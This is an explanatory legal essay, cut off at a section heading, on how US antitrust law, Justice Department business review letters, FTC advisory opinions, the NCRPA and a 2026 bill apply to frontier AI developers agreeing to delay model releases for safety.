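# Government approval, notification and certification of agreements between competitors, and their use for AI safety

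## What does advance clearance of a competitor agreement do?

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits what rival firms may agree with one another. Firms that want to cooperate in a way the law might forbid can go ahead and defend the agreement if somebody sues. In some countries and industries, they can also submit the agreement first to a public authority, which may grant anything from a letter of reassurance to complete immunity. "Advance clearance" is a loose name for all such procedures. American exporters and shipping lines have used them for decades, the European Union ran a general procedure until 2004, and Australia still has one.

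Advance clearance lets firms learn at least part of their legal position before they act, rather than from a court, perhaps years afterwards. How useful it is depends on who has to respect the authority's decision, because in the United States several parties can sue over the same agreement.

Advance clearance now matters to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because some of their leaders want to be able to make delay agreements. In these agreements, competitors postpone or limit the training or release of models for safety reasons.

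### The law that makes clearance worth having

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court wrote in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that Section 1 "cannot mean what it says", because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw most commerce. One of the Court's examples was an English case of 1711 about a man who sold a bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. Although the promise restrained trade, the English court upheld it because it applied for a limited time in a limited area and made the business easier to sell.

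American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. A court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, after looking at the industry, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it. These cases are slow and expensive, but defendants can win them. But agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or restrict output are ordinarily per se illegal, meaning a court condemns them without examining their reasons or effects. Once a judge has classified an agreement this way, the defendants can dispute little except whether they made it.

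Who can bring a case matters as much as the legal standard. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Nicholas Felstead, 2025) lists four groups that can. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division can bring civil and criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust statutes. Private plaintiffs, meaning customers and other businesses, can also sue, and they bring most of the country's antitrust suits. A private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the proven loss (treble damages), and a class action lets millions of customers with small losses sue together.

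One party's decision not to sue doesn't bind the others. If the Antitrust Division writes to three companies that it has no intention of suing them, the attorney general of California can still sue, and so can a subscriber in Ohio. A suit by another plaintiff often costs companies more than one by a federal agency.

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* want treble damages and an injunction. They object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that frontier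 developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress. He conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. The government need not join the talks, he wrote in a passage quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), but it would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered that his company saw no need to wait for an exemption. The subscribers' lawyers cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, and rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. In Washington, senators had meanwhile tried to add an AI antitrust exemption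 to the defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The chair of the FTC doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

### Why a delay agreement is the hardest case

Much safety cooperation raises little antitrust difficulty. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and neither had to stop selling anything. A delay agreement raises more difficulty because its purpose is to hold back products.

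Felstead (2026) wrote *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* after the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI systems that build their own successors. In that essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The condition makes practical sense because a company that stops alone gives up the lead to a company that continues and may be less careful. A useful pause therefore needs several leading companies, each able to check on the others.

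An antitrust lawyer, though, would see that as direct competitors agreeing when they will and will not bring products to market, which is in form an output restriction. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football on television, the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The competitors could argue that the per se rule should not apply to them. The Court declined to apply it in that case because a sports league cannot exist unless the teams agree on some restraints. It has also hesitated to apply the rule to types of arrangement that judges have seldom seen, and an agreement to delay dangerous AI capabilities would be new to them. But the NCAA still lost under the rule of reason, so a delay agreement could escape the per se rule and still be found unlawful.

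The exposure varies a good deal with the design. Felstead works from a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses work on it. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate, add safeguards and resume once they meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe several ways of committing companies to this, and the antitrust risk rises with the commitment:

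- Under purely voluntary pausing, nobody promises anything. Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. Section 1 requires an agreement, so a decision that a company really does take alone falls outside it.
- With a shared auditor, each company signs its own contract with the same outside evaluator and promises to pause when the evaluator reports a failure, whether the failing model is its own or a competitor's. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct pact, since an independent auditor and objective tests could help the companies argue for the rule of reason. It may still function as a joint restraint, because one company's bad result holds back another company's product.
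- In a formal pact the companies contract with one another to pause. This runs the plainest risk of per se condemnation.

Conduct described as "voluntary" may still involve an agreement. Courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because rivals watch one another and behave alike. But executives who publicly say what they would do if others did the same come close to the line between parallel decisions and an agreement, and *Buist* is largely a dispute about whether the September statements crossed it.

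Felstead observes that the features that make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff challenge it in court. Firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating would stop a nervous company from defecting, but a plaintiff could also use them to show that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vaguer arrangement is legally safer but less likely to hold.

A legal requirement to pause avoids the problem, because a company that obeys a statute has not conspired with anyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned towards legislation in November, with proposals that include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Until such a law exists, companies that want to delay together have to agree to do so, and Section 1 applies to that agreement.

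### Why safety is a poor defence

One might expect a court to excuse an agreement that prevents a catastrophe. The *Professional Engineers* case is the main reason to doubt it.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to submit competitive bids. A client had to choose one engineer on background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. When the government sued in 1972, the Society replied that bidding would push engineers towards cheap, inferior designs and so endanger the public. The trial court made no findings on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that none were necessary.

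In the opinion on Justia, the Court was willing to assume that competition sometimes leads suppliers to sell defective products, but this did not change the outcome. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and under the rule of reason courts consider only how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for a particular trade. The Court called the Society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that cars, drugs, foods and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute. An industry that considers itself unsuited to competition must make that case to Congress, which had already exempted farm cooperatives, insurers and others to varying degrees.

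Under the decision, an engineer who privately declined to quote a price before understanding the job did nothing unlawful. The Court also noted in a footnote that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety where they had no anticompetitive effect and reasonably served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public. Unlike the majority, Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have left open whether the rule of reason, as applied to professions, could ever count benefits other than competition. He thought the ban was far too broad in any event, because it kept clients from comparing prices even when every engineer had full information about the project.

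Blackmun's point offers the best way to distinguish a delay agreement from the engineers' ban. The engineers banned bidding on every project, simple or complicated. An agreement that takes effect only when a model fails a specific test restrains much less and ties the restraint to the danger. Felstead adds that the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by test results. He does not put much weight on this, and a company's lawyers probably should not either, because a separate opinion by two justices in 1978 offers little protection against treble damages.

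Antitrust specialists disagree about how far *Professional Engineers* reaches. In an informal poll published as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several thought that ordinary principles could deal with legitimate safety cooperation. One objected that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out weighing safety benefits against lost competition, and that such weighing is in any case beyond the remit and expertise of the antitrust agencies. If that objection is right, a court or agency cannot approve a delay agreement on safety grounds under existing law, and would need a statute requiring it to consider safety.

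### A sixty-day agreement

In a hypothetical agreement, three frontier developers, A, B and C, agree on a test of how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, and on a level of help that counts as dangerous. If any developer's model reaches that level, all three withhold comparable models for 60 days. A shared auditor checks that they comply.

Suppose A's model reaches the level. A could have withheld it alone, and no plaintiff would have had a case. But B has a comparable model ready to sell, and its customers must wait two months because of a result in A's laboratory. The clause that makes B wait provides most of the safety benefit, since without it B could take A's customers during the delay and A would have good reason to regret testing so carefully. The same clause also creates most of the legal risk. If 20 million of B's subscribers could each prove a loss of five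 dollars, the total loss would be $100 million and treble damages would be $300 million.

The other parts look easier to defend. A common test resembles ordinary standard-setting. The auditor lets the companies check on one another without opening their files to competitors, although the contract that appoints the auditor also documents the agreement. A lawyer for the three would try to argue that the whole agreement is good for competition, perhaps because customers buy more from an industry whose models have passed a test they trust. That argument alone seems unlikely to justify the 60-day delay. The real reason for the delay is safety, since releasing the models might help someone kill a great many people.

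### Opinions, notifications and approvals

The three developers would therefore like an answer before they sign. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight, leave more room for collective safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. There are three basic types of advance clearance.

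In an informal opinion, an authority says whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The opinion does not change the law that applies to the agreement. The Justice Department issues business review letters, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that frontier developers could ask for a business review letter, though he considers this more onerous than general guidelines from the agencies. Experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce mostly opposed an exemption and welcomed guidance, and some mentioned these letters.

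Under a notification system, companies file their agreement with an authority and gain protection or permission either by filing or because the authority does not respond. No one in government has to decide that the agreement is good.

Approval requires a decision by the authority, which applies a legal test. The companies are protected only if it approves the agreement. Some laws call this "certification" or "authorisation". In the United States, for example, the Commerce Department issues certificates of review to exporters under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982.

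An antitrust exemption, by contrast, is a legal rule that shields specified conduct from some or all antitrust liability. Congress can grant one outright, without involving any authority, or make it conditional on a filing or an approval. The "waiver" in Amodei's essay could mean any of these. But no American agency has a general power to stop private plaintiffs from suing under Section 1, so a waiver that blocked a suit like *Buist* would need the backing of an Act of Congress.

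The three developers would learn less from the label than from the details, and they would first want to know who decides. The Antitrust Division understands markets but has no special knowledge of biological weapons, and the reverse is true of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the Commerce Department. Whoever reviews the file has to judge both whether 60 days is longer than the danger requires and whether the pact is a cover for protecting A's lead.

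Clearance also depends on the test the authority applies. If the authority may consider only competition, the developers, like the engineers, have to try to present a safety measure as a commercial benefit. A statute can instead direct the authority to weigh benefits to the public, which makes evidence about biological weapons relevant. The choice of test probably decides more delay agreements than any other choice, because it determines whether the authority can consider their real justification.

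The effect of an authority's silence depends on the system. A company that asks for an informal opinion and hears nothing has gained nothing. In a notification system, silence after a waiting period may be what the company wants. Where the law requires approval, an authority that never answers has in practice refused, unless the law sets a deadline and says what happens when it passes. Delay would hurt the three developers less at the start, when they can seek clearance before any model has failed the test, than later, when a new model has outgrown the test and they need to replace it quickly.

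Clearances differ in whom they bind. The weakest states only one agency's present intentions. A stronger one bars action by every federal enforcer, and the strongest also bars action by state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection by letting joint research ventures limit their exposure to actual instead of treble damages. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, and the output restriction is the part of the 60-day agreement that most needs protection. No American clearance binds the European Commission or any other foreign authority, and all three developers sell abroad.

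Protection may last for a fixed term, for as long as the facts match what the companies described, or until the authority withdraws it. A fixed term is hard to set for AI because a test that suits this year's models may measure very little in the next generation. A ten-year clearance could end up protecting a restraint that no longer serves its safety purpose, while a six-month one would require developers to keep preparing new applications. If the authority withdraws clearance on day 30 of a 60-day delay, the developers need to know whether they are liable only for what they do from day 31 or for the first month as well. Where the law leaves that open, a cautious general counsel will assume that liability covers the first month and advise against signing.

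## What are a Justice Department letter and an FTC opinion worth?

Without waiting for Congress, the three developers could ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Asking costs far less than fighting a lawsuit, but neither answer would protect them from their customers' claims for treble damages.

### Asking the Justice Department

The Department of Justice has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, according to its *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, a federal regulation (28 CFR 50.6). It can only state whether it intends to sue. This practice began with the "railroad release", in which the Antitrust Division agreed to forgo criminal antitrust charges. The Division later extended it to mergers and other business conduct.

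Any company or group of companies may write to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Division. The reply covers only the companies that joined the request, so it would not cover a fourth developer that signed the 60-day agreement later.

The Division considers only proposed conduct. The regulation gives no reason, but letters about existing conduct would let companies act first and apply only once somebody noticed. The limit is awkward for AI companies because the subscribers in *Buist* allege that an agreement already exists. If developers have begun to hold back models together, they can get a letter only about steps they have not yet taken.

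The companies must disclose everything relevant, including complete copies of the operative documents and a written account of any oral side agreements. The Division can ask for more and investigate on its own. The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what to send at the start for a quicker answer on the two most common subjects, joint ventures and exchanges of information. A joint venture supplies market shares, a list of its ten largest customers, a list of firms that could enter the market within a year or two, and the participants' business plans from the previous two years. Companies planning an information exchange send a sample of the information and describe how they will keep one firm's data from reaching its competitors. The 60-day agreement doesn't fit either list well, because its warnings about failed tests are an exchange of information but its delay is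 not.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division may refuse to consider a request. If it reviews one, it can say whether it intends to challenge the proposed conduct, decline to take a position, or respond in some other way. The requester can rely only on a signed letter, not on encouragement from an official over the phone.

The Division publishes the request and its reply on the day it answers. It releases the supporting documents within 30 days and keeps them public for a year, unless the companies show good cause for withholding particular ones. Companies can withdraw a request at any time, but the Division may keep their documents and use them for any governmental purpose. Disclosure is a real drawback of asking, because a published request would give a future plaintiff the written terms of the agreement, which the lawyers in *Buist* did not have, and the names of everyone planning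 to sign it.

A favourable letter states the Division's intention on the date of the letter, and the Division stays free to sue later. According to the regulation, however, the Division has never brought a criminal case against parties that received such a letter after disclosing everything in their request. This matters to executives because a Sherman Act conviction carries up to ten years in prison.

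### Asking the FTC

The FTC's rules, at 16 CFR 1.1 to 1.4, allow either the commissioners or the staff to issue advisory opinions. According to the FTC's *Advisory Opinions*, the commissioners answer requests that raise a substantial or novel question without clear precedent, or whose subject is of significant public interest, and the staff answer the rest. A delay agreement between frontier developers would seem to qualify for an opinion from the commissioners on both grounds.

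A request to the FTC might still go unanswered. The FTC does not answer hypothetical questions, and it ordinarily turns away requests about conduct that it or another government agency is already investigating. It also turns away questions that it could answer only after extensive investigation or testing. This could be a serious obstacle, since somebody would have to examine whether the developers' test measures how much a model helps with biological weapons and whether repairing a model takes 60 days.

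An opinion from the commissioners gives a company more protection than a business review letter for what it did before the advice was withdrawn. The Commission can rescind its opinion when the public interest requires, but it must notify the company. It promises not to proceed over anything the company did in good-faith reliance on the opinion, provided that the company had presented all the relevant facts and stopped promptly once notified. If the Commission rescinded its opinion on day 30 of a 60-day delay in releasing models, the developers could release them and face no FTC case over the first 30 days. The Division's procedure contains no such promise for civil cases. FTC staff opinions don't contain one either, and the Commission remains free to rescind them and start an enforcement proceeding. The FTC publishes both the request and the opinion as soon as the applicant has its answer.

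Strictly speaking, a business review letter binds nobody, including the Division. A Commission opinion binds the Commission only for past conduct undertaken in good faith, and it does not bind the Division.

State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, because Congress and the state legislatures gave them that right and an agency official cannot waive it by letter. A judge may find the Division's reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it. A plaintiff's lawyer may hesitate to bring a case that the Division has examined and declined to bring.

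### How many, and how fast

Few companies use either procedure. In most recent years the Division has published at most a few letters, though it issued more in 2020, partly under a faster pandemic procedure. The FTC's online library lists 387 advisory opinions, but these span many years and include opinions on consumer protection, such as one on mercury disclosures for light bulbs, as well as competition.

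When a request about a joint venture or information exchange arrives with the full set of documents, the Division aims to answer within 60 to 90 days, which the Department of Justice calls a target, not a deadline. More complicated requests have taken longer. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes technical standards, requested a letter in September 2014 and received it in February 2015. Avanci, which licenses wireless patents to carmakers, applied in November 2019 and got its letter in July 2020. At that pace, the review would take two to four times as long as the delay the developers want reviewed. That would be workable if they applied well before any model failed the test, but not if they had to apply again every time they changed the test.

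### The letter to IEEE

The IEEE letter is also the best evidence of how long this kind of assurance lasts. IEEE's standards include Wi-Fi, and nobody can make a Wi-Fi device without using patents owned by many companies. IEEE therefore asks patent owners to promise to license their patents on reasonable terms. In 2014 it proposed to define that promise more precisely. Patent owners who had made the promise would mostly lose the right to ask a court to block a product, and the new policy recommended basing royalties on the value of a small component instead of a whole phone. Device makers stood to pay less. Opponents thought device makers were using IEEE to push down the price of patents, which would be an antitrust problem.

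In February 2015 the Division wrote that it had no present intention of challenging the policy and that the policy could benefit competition, and IEEE adopted it. In September 2020, under a new head, Makan Delrahim, the Division sent IEEE a supplement to the letter. Delrahim objected that others had cited the 2015 letter as an endorsement, warned that the policy might discourage innovation, and urged IEEE to reconsider it. In April 2021, after another change of administration, the Department reclassified the supplement on its website from a business review letter to advocacy. IEEE loosened the disputed terms in 2022.

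The Division never sued IEEE over the policy, so the 2015 letter held in the narrowest sense. But IEEE received three different signals about the policy in a little over six years, and they followed changes in the Division's leadership more closely than changes in IEEE's conduct. Patent royalties also draw much less public attention than the pace of AI development, so a letter about AI may be more vulnerable to a change in leadership.

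### The missing guidelines

Until recently, companies that didn't want to file a request could rely on general guidance. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under the guidelines' safe harbour, the agencies would ordinarily leave a collaboration alone if its participants together held no more than 20 per cent of the market.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. They argued that the guidelines no longer reflected the case law and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*. They also objected that the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented as a commissioner and now chairs the FTC, later said in an FTC announcement that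 the decision came from "spite and resentment".

The loss mattered less for delay agreements than the complaints might suggest. The leading frontier developers' combined market share would almost certainly exceed 20 per cent, and the safe harbour never covered agreements that are per se illegal. The uncertainty matters more for milder cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about attempts to copy their models by training on the models' answers. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another.

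In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. The Department of Justice (2026) later moved the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May. Several commenters asked for safe harbours for AI safety work:

- The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, wanted one covering both AI safety and cybersecurity, which the agencies would design with help from technical agencies. It argued that the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information deals with things like threat signatures and IP addresses, and does not adequately cover newer problems such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
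- Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, proposed protection for common safety tests, incident reporting and measures against misuse. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, would exclude naked agreements on output, and attached the condition that safety must not be a pretext for a cartel.
- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), supported safe harbours for shared evaluations and for warnings about misuse, but not for firms with market power in highly concentrated industries. It wanted the agencies to stay suspicious when competitors exchange their future output or innovation plans.

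ICLE asked the agencies to restore the 20 per cent threshold and add one of 25 per cent for joint research. Its proposal would keep the old exception for per se illegal agreements.

The 60-day agreement would be hard to protect under any of these proposals. Andreessen Horowitz's version would probably exclude the largest developers even from the protection for testing, since the firm wrote mainly on behalf of start-ups. The firm has a commercial interest in this position, but others share its worry that big companies will use safety to keep out small ones.

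The agencies were still working on the guidelines on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should cover. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by early December.

### Guidance or an exemption?

In November the Chamber, a business lobby, polled a small panel of experts, and most preferred guidance to an exemption for AI safety agreements. Because the panel was small and answered anonymously, the poll shows which arguments specialists find attractive but little about how many specialists hold them. One expert wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters or FTC opinions, and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a business review letter suited the problem well, but wished they had more confidence in today's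 agencies.

Another respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. This is a fair point for a fast-moving technology, but the same flexibility means a company cannot rely on guidance for long, as those that had planned around the 2000 guidelines discovered.

### What A, B and C would get

Suppose the three developers send the Division their draft agreement and the auditor's contract. The Division might well reply that it has no present intention of challenging the common test or the auditor, as long as the auditor shares nothing about a company's results or plans with the others except the fact of a failure, but decline to take a position on the clause that makes B wait.

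A broader letter would also cover the waiting clause, perhaps on condition that the delay ends early if A repairs its model and that nobody discusses prices or customers. *Professional Engineers* would not necessarily prevent this, because that decision limits what a court may count in an agreement's favour, not the Division's discretion to decline a case it might win. But a letter based on that discretion would give a court little reason to think the agreement lawful, so it would help the developers least against private plaintiffs.

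In late 2026 even the narrower letter might be hard to get. A senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before deciding whether the collaborations were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The administration reacted less favorably to the companies' request for a broad exemption, judging by the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

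With the generous letter, the developers would have little reason to fear prosecution, and a civil suit by the Division would be unlikely while its present leaders stayed. Any state could still sue, and so could the FTC unless its commissioners had given their own opinion. B's subscribers would keep their $300 million claim, and their lawyers could read the agreement in the Division's public file. The developers could lower the risk by dropping the waiting clause and asking only about the test and the auditor, but B would then be free to release its model while A held back.

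## What does filing a notice with the government achieve?

Congress can limit private plaintiffs' claims, which a business review letter cannot do, and it has done so for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (15 U.S.C. 4301–4306), companies that file a short notice about their venture owe a successful plaintiff the actual loss instead of three times that amount, and they do not need government approval. The Act does not cover agreements to hold back products. A bill from July 2026 would let AI developers make such agreements after sending a notice to the Justice Department.

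### How the 1993 Act works

The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993) defines a joint venture as two or more companies working together on experiments, engineering techniques, prototypes or production, or to collect and exchange research information. They do not have to form a new company. Congress passed the Act for joint research in 1984, extended it to joint production in 1993 and added standards organisations in 2004.

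A joint venture that fits the definition gets two advantages without filing anything. First, courts must judge it under the rule of reason rather than condemn it per se, under both state and federal antitrust law. Second, it may be able to recover its legal fees. Normally only a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case recovers fees from the other side, but the Act lets a venture that wins recover its fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

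The limit on damages comes only with filing, which takes a few steps:

1. The companies sign a written agreement to form the venture.
2. Within 90 days, one of them writes to the Antitrust Division and the FTC, naming the parties and describing the venture's nature and objectives.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the letter, the government publishes a notice in the Federal Register, its official daily journal. The notice names the parties and describes their planned work in general terms. Everything else in the filing stays confidential.
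4. The limit on damages takes effect when the notice appears or, if the government publishes late, once the 30 days have passed.
5. If a company joins or leaves, the venture has 90 days to report the change, or it loses the protection.

The applicants also draft the public notice themselves. The Department of Justice's guide, *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, specifies the notice's margins but is less exact about how much the companies must say about their plans. A venture that makes products must also have its main production facilities in the United States, and the companies behind it must be American or come from countries whose antitrust law treats American firms in such ventures no less favorably than domestic ones.

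Nobody in government decides whether the venture is a good idea. The agencies can still investigate it and sue, and neither side in a later case can use the agencies' handling of the filing as evidence that the venture was lawful or unlawful.

### What a filing is worth

Suppose A, B and C open a joint laboratory to test their models, and a court later finds that the laboratory unreasonably reduced competition and cost business customers $40 million. If the three never filed a notice, they owe treble damages of $120 million plus the customers' legal costs, say $5 million, for a total of $125 million. If they filed, they owe $40 million, the same legal costs, and interest from the date of the injury, which the Act requires courts to add unless that would be unjust. At 4 per cent simple interest over three years, the interest is $4.8 million and the total is $49.8 million.

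The limit applies only to claims that plaintiffs file after it takes effect. If the developers sign on 1 March and use all 90 days, they file on 30 May, and the government has until 29 June to publish. A customer who sues on 15 June can still claim treble damages. The limit also covers only conduct within the scope of the notice. If the laboratory's staff start comparing launch dates, the companies get no protection for that.

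The effect on behaviour is harder to measure. Felstead calls the Act a well-established way to reduce antitrust exposure. But the Department's guide gives no total for filings and no evidence that the companies that filed would not have collaborated otherwise. Finding the total requires counting notices in the Federal Register.

### Why testing may fit and a delay does not

Joint safety testing resembles the research that the Act describes. Felstead thinks the Act would likely cover developers who jointly design and test protocols for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) or exchange technical benchmarks. He relies partly on the phrase "testing of models" in the definition, although Congress in 1984 presumably had physical models in mind. His argument holds without that phrase, since the definition also covers systematic study and the exchange of research information.

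Felstead notes that the definition seems wide enough to cover informal cooperation, but the section that guarantees the rule of reason mentions only making or performing a contract. The filing deadline also runs from a written agreement. Two researchers at rival companies who compare notes by phone about a new jailbreak have neither a contract nor a written agreement.

He also wonders whether a shared auditor could count as a standards organisation. That looks difficult, because the Act requires such an organisation to use open, balanced and consensus-based procedures with a right of appeal, and an auditor hired by three companies probably wouldn't work that way. Even if it qualified, the auditor would get most of the benefit, because a company that takes part in writing a standard and stands to profit from it remains liable for treble damages.

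The 60-day delay fails for a more basic reason. The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of a participant's products or services, with narrow exceptions, such as for licensing the venture's own inventions. The clause that makes B wait falls under this exclusion because it restricts the provision of B's model. If the developers also agreed to pause training, further exclusions would apply, which cover limits on production outside the venture and on a participant's other research.

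The Act also excludes agreements that allocate a market between competitors. A pause that treats all three companies alike may not do that, but one that let A go on serving hospitals while B served banks would allocate the market.

An excluded clause gets neither the automatic advantages nor those that come with filing. The developers could file a notice for the laboratory and limit their damages for it, but B's subscribers could still claim $300 million over the delay, and a court could still hold the delay illegal per se.

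Felstead proposes amending the Act to add an exception for output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, such as a pause after developers discover a new vulnerability or unexpected capability. Developers would have to agree on any restriction through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, and the law would narrowly define what could trigger one.

This would reduce the companies' legal risk from the 60-day agreement but not remove it. The subscribers' maximum claim would fall from $300 million to $100 million plus interest and costs, and courts would have to judge the agreement under the rule of reason. But under the Act, courts consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and the engineers lost in 1978 because of the same limit. A judge could accept that the pause prevented a biological attack and still be unable to count that in its favor. Congress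 would also have to amend several exclusions, because an exception for withheld sales alone would not cover a pause in training or research.

### What the 2026 bill would do

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914) directly addresses the 1978 problem. Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat). Their announcement, Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), focuses on distillation, in which foreign laboratories train their models on answers collected from American ones. Google is the only frontier developer among the endorsers it lists. The sponsors' one-page summary, Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security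 Risks Act*, mentions only the sharing of threat information and assistance when it describes what companies may do.

The text goes well beyond that. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
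- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

Under the bill, companies may exchange information and assistance about these risks without telling the government. They must act in good faith and only for security, and a company that receives information must have reasonable internal controls to prevent its use for other purposes. The permission does not cover price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information.

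Before competitors jointly delay or limit the release, training, testing or other handling of AI, the bill requires them to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice that names the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait for a set period, an approval or a reply, so the three developers could stop work the same day they send their notice. American shipping lines, by contrast, have to wait after filing theirs. The notice stays secret, and the government may use it only in connection with an injunction.

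It is unclear how many notices the 60-day agreement would need. The developers sign once, but each delay begins only when a model fails the test, and the notice has to describe a specific risk. A careful lawyer would probably file one at signing and another after every failure.

The exemption covers both state and federal antitrust law, because the bill borrows its definition of antitrust law from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. But the exemption is an affirmative defence, so plaintiffs can still sue, and the companies then have to prove that it applies. They must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. An action can meet the bill's definition of "exclusive purpose" if no more than an insubstantial part of it serves other purposes.

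If A, B and C prove it, B's subscribers get nothing. If they fail, the subscribers can again claim $300 million. There is no intermediate result like the $100 million under Felstead's amendment. The outcome could depend heavily on internal messages. An email in which A's head of sales welcomes two months without competition from B would greatly help the plaintiffs, even if A's safety team had proposed the delay for honest reasons.

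The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies cannot prove their purpose, or if they can but the Attorney General shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, if a fourth developer, D, has weaker safeguards, refuses to join and takes the lead because of the delay, a biological attack might become more likely, even if A, B and C were sincere. An injunction on this ground would end the delay without making the companies liable for the days already past. The Antitrust Division would have to argue about the risk of biological weapons, and the bill gives CAISI no part in the decision.

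Neither test includes harm to competition. If the companies prove their purpose and the delay does not raise the risks, the size of their customers' losses does not matter. *Professional Engineers* left the choice to disregard such harm to Congress, and a law containing these tests is roughly how Congress would make it.

### The argument for notice without approval

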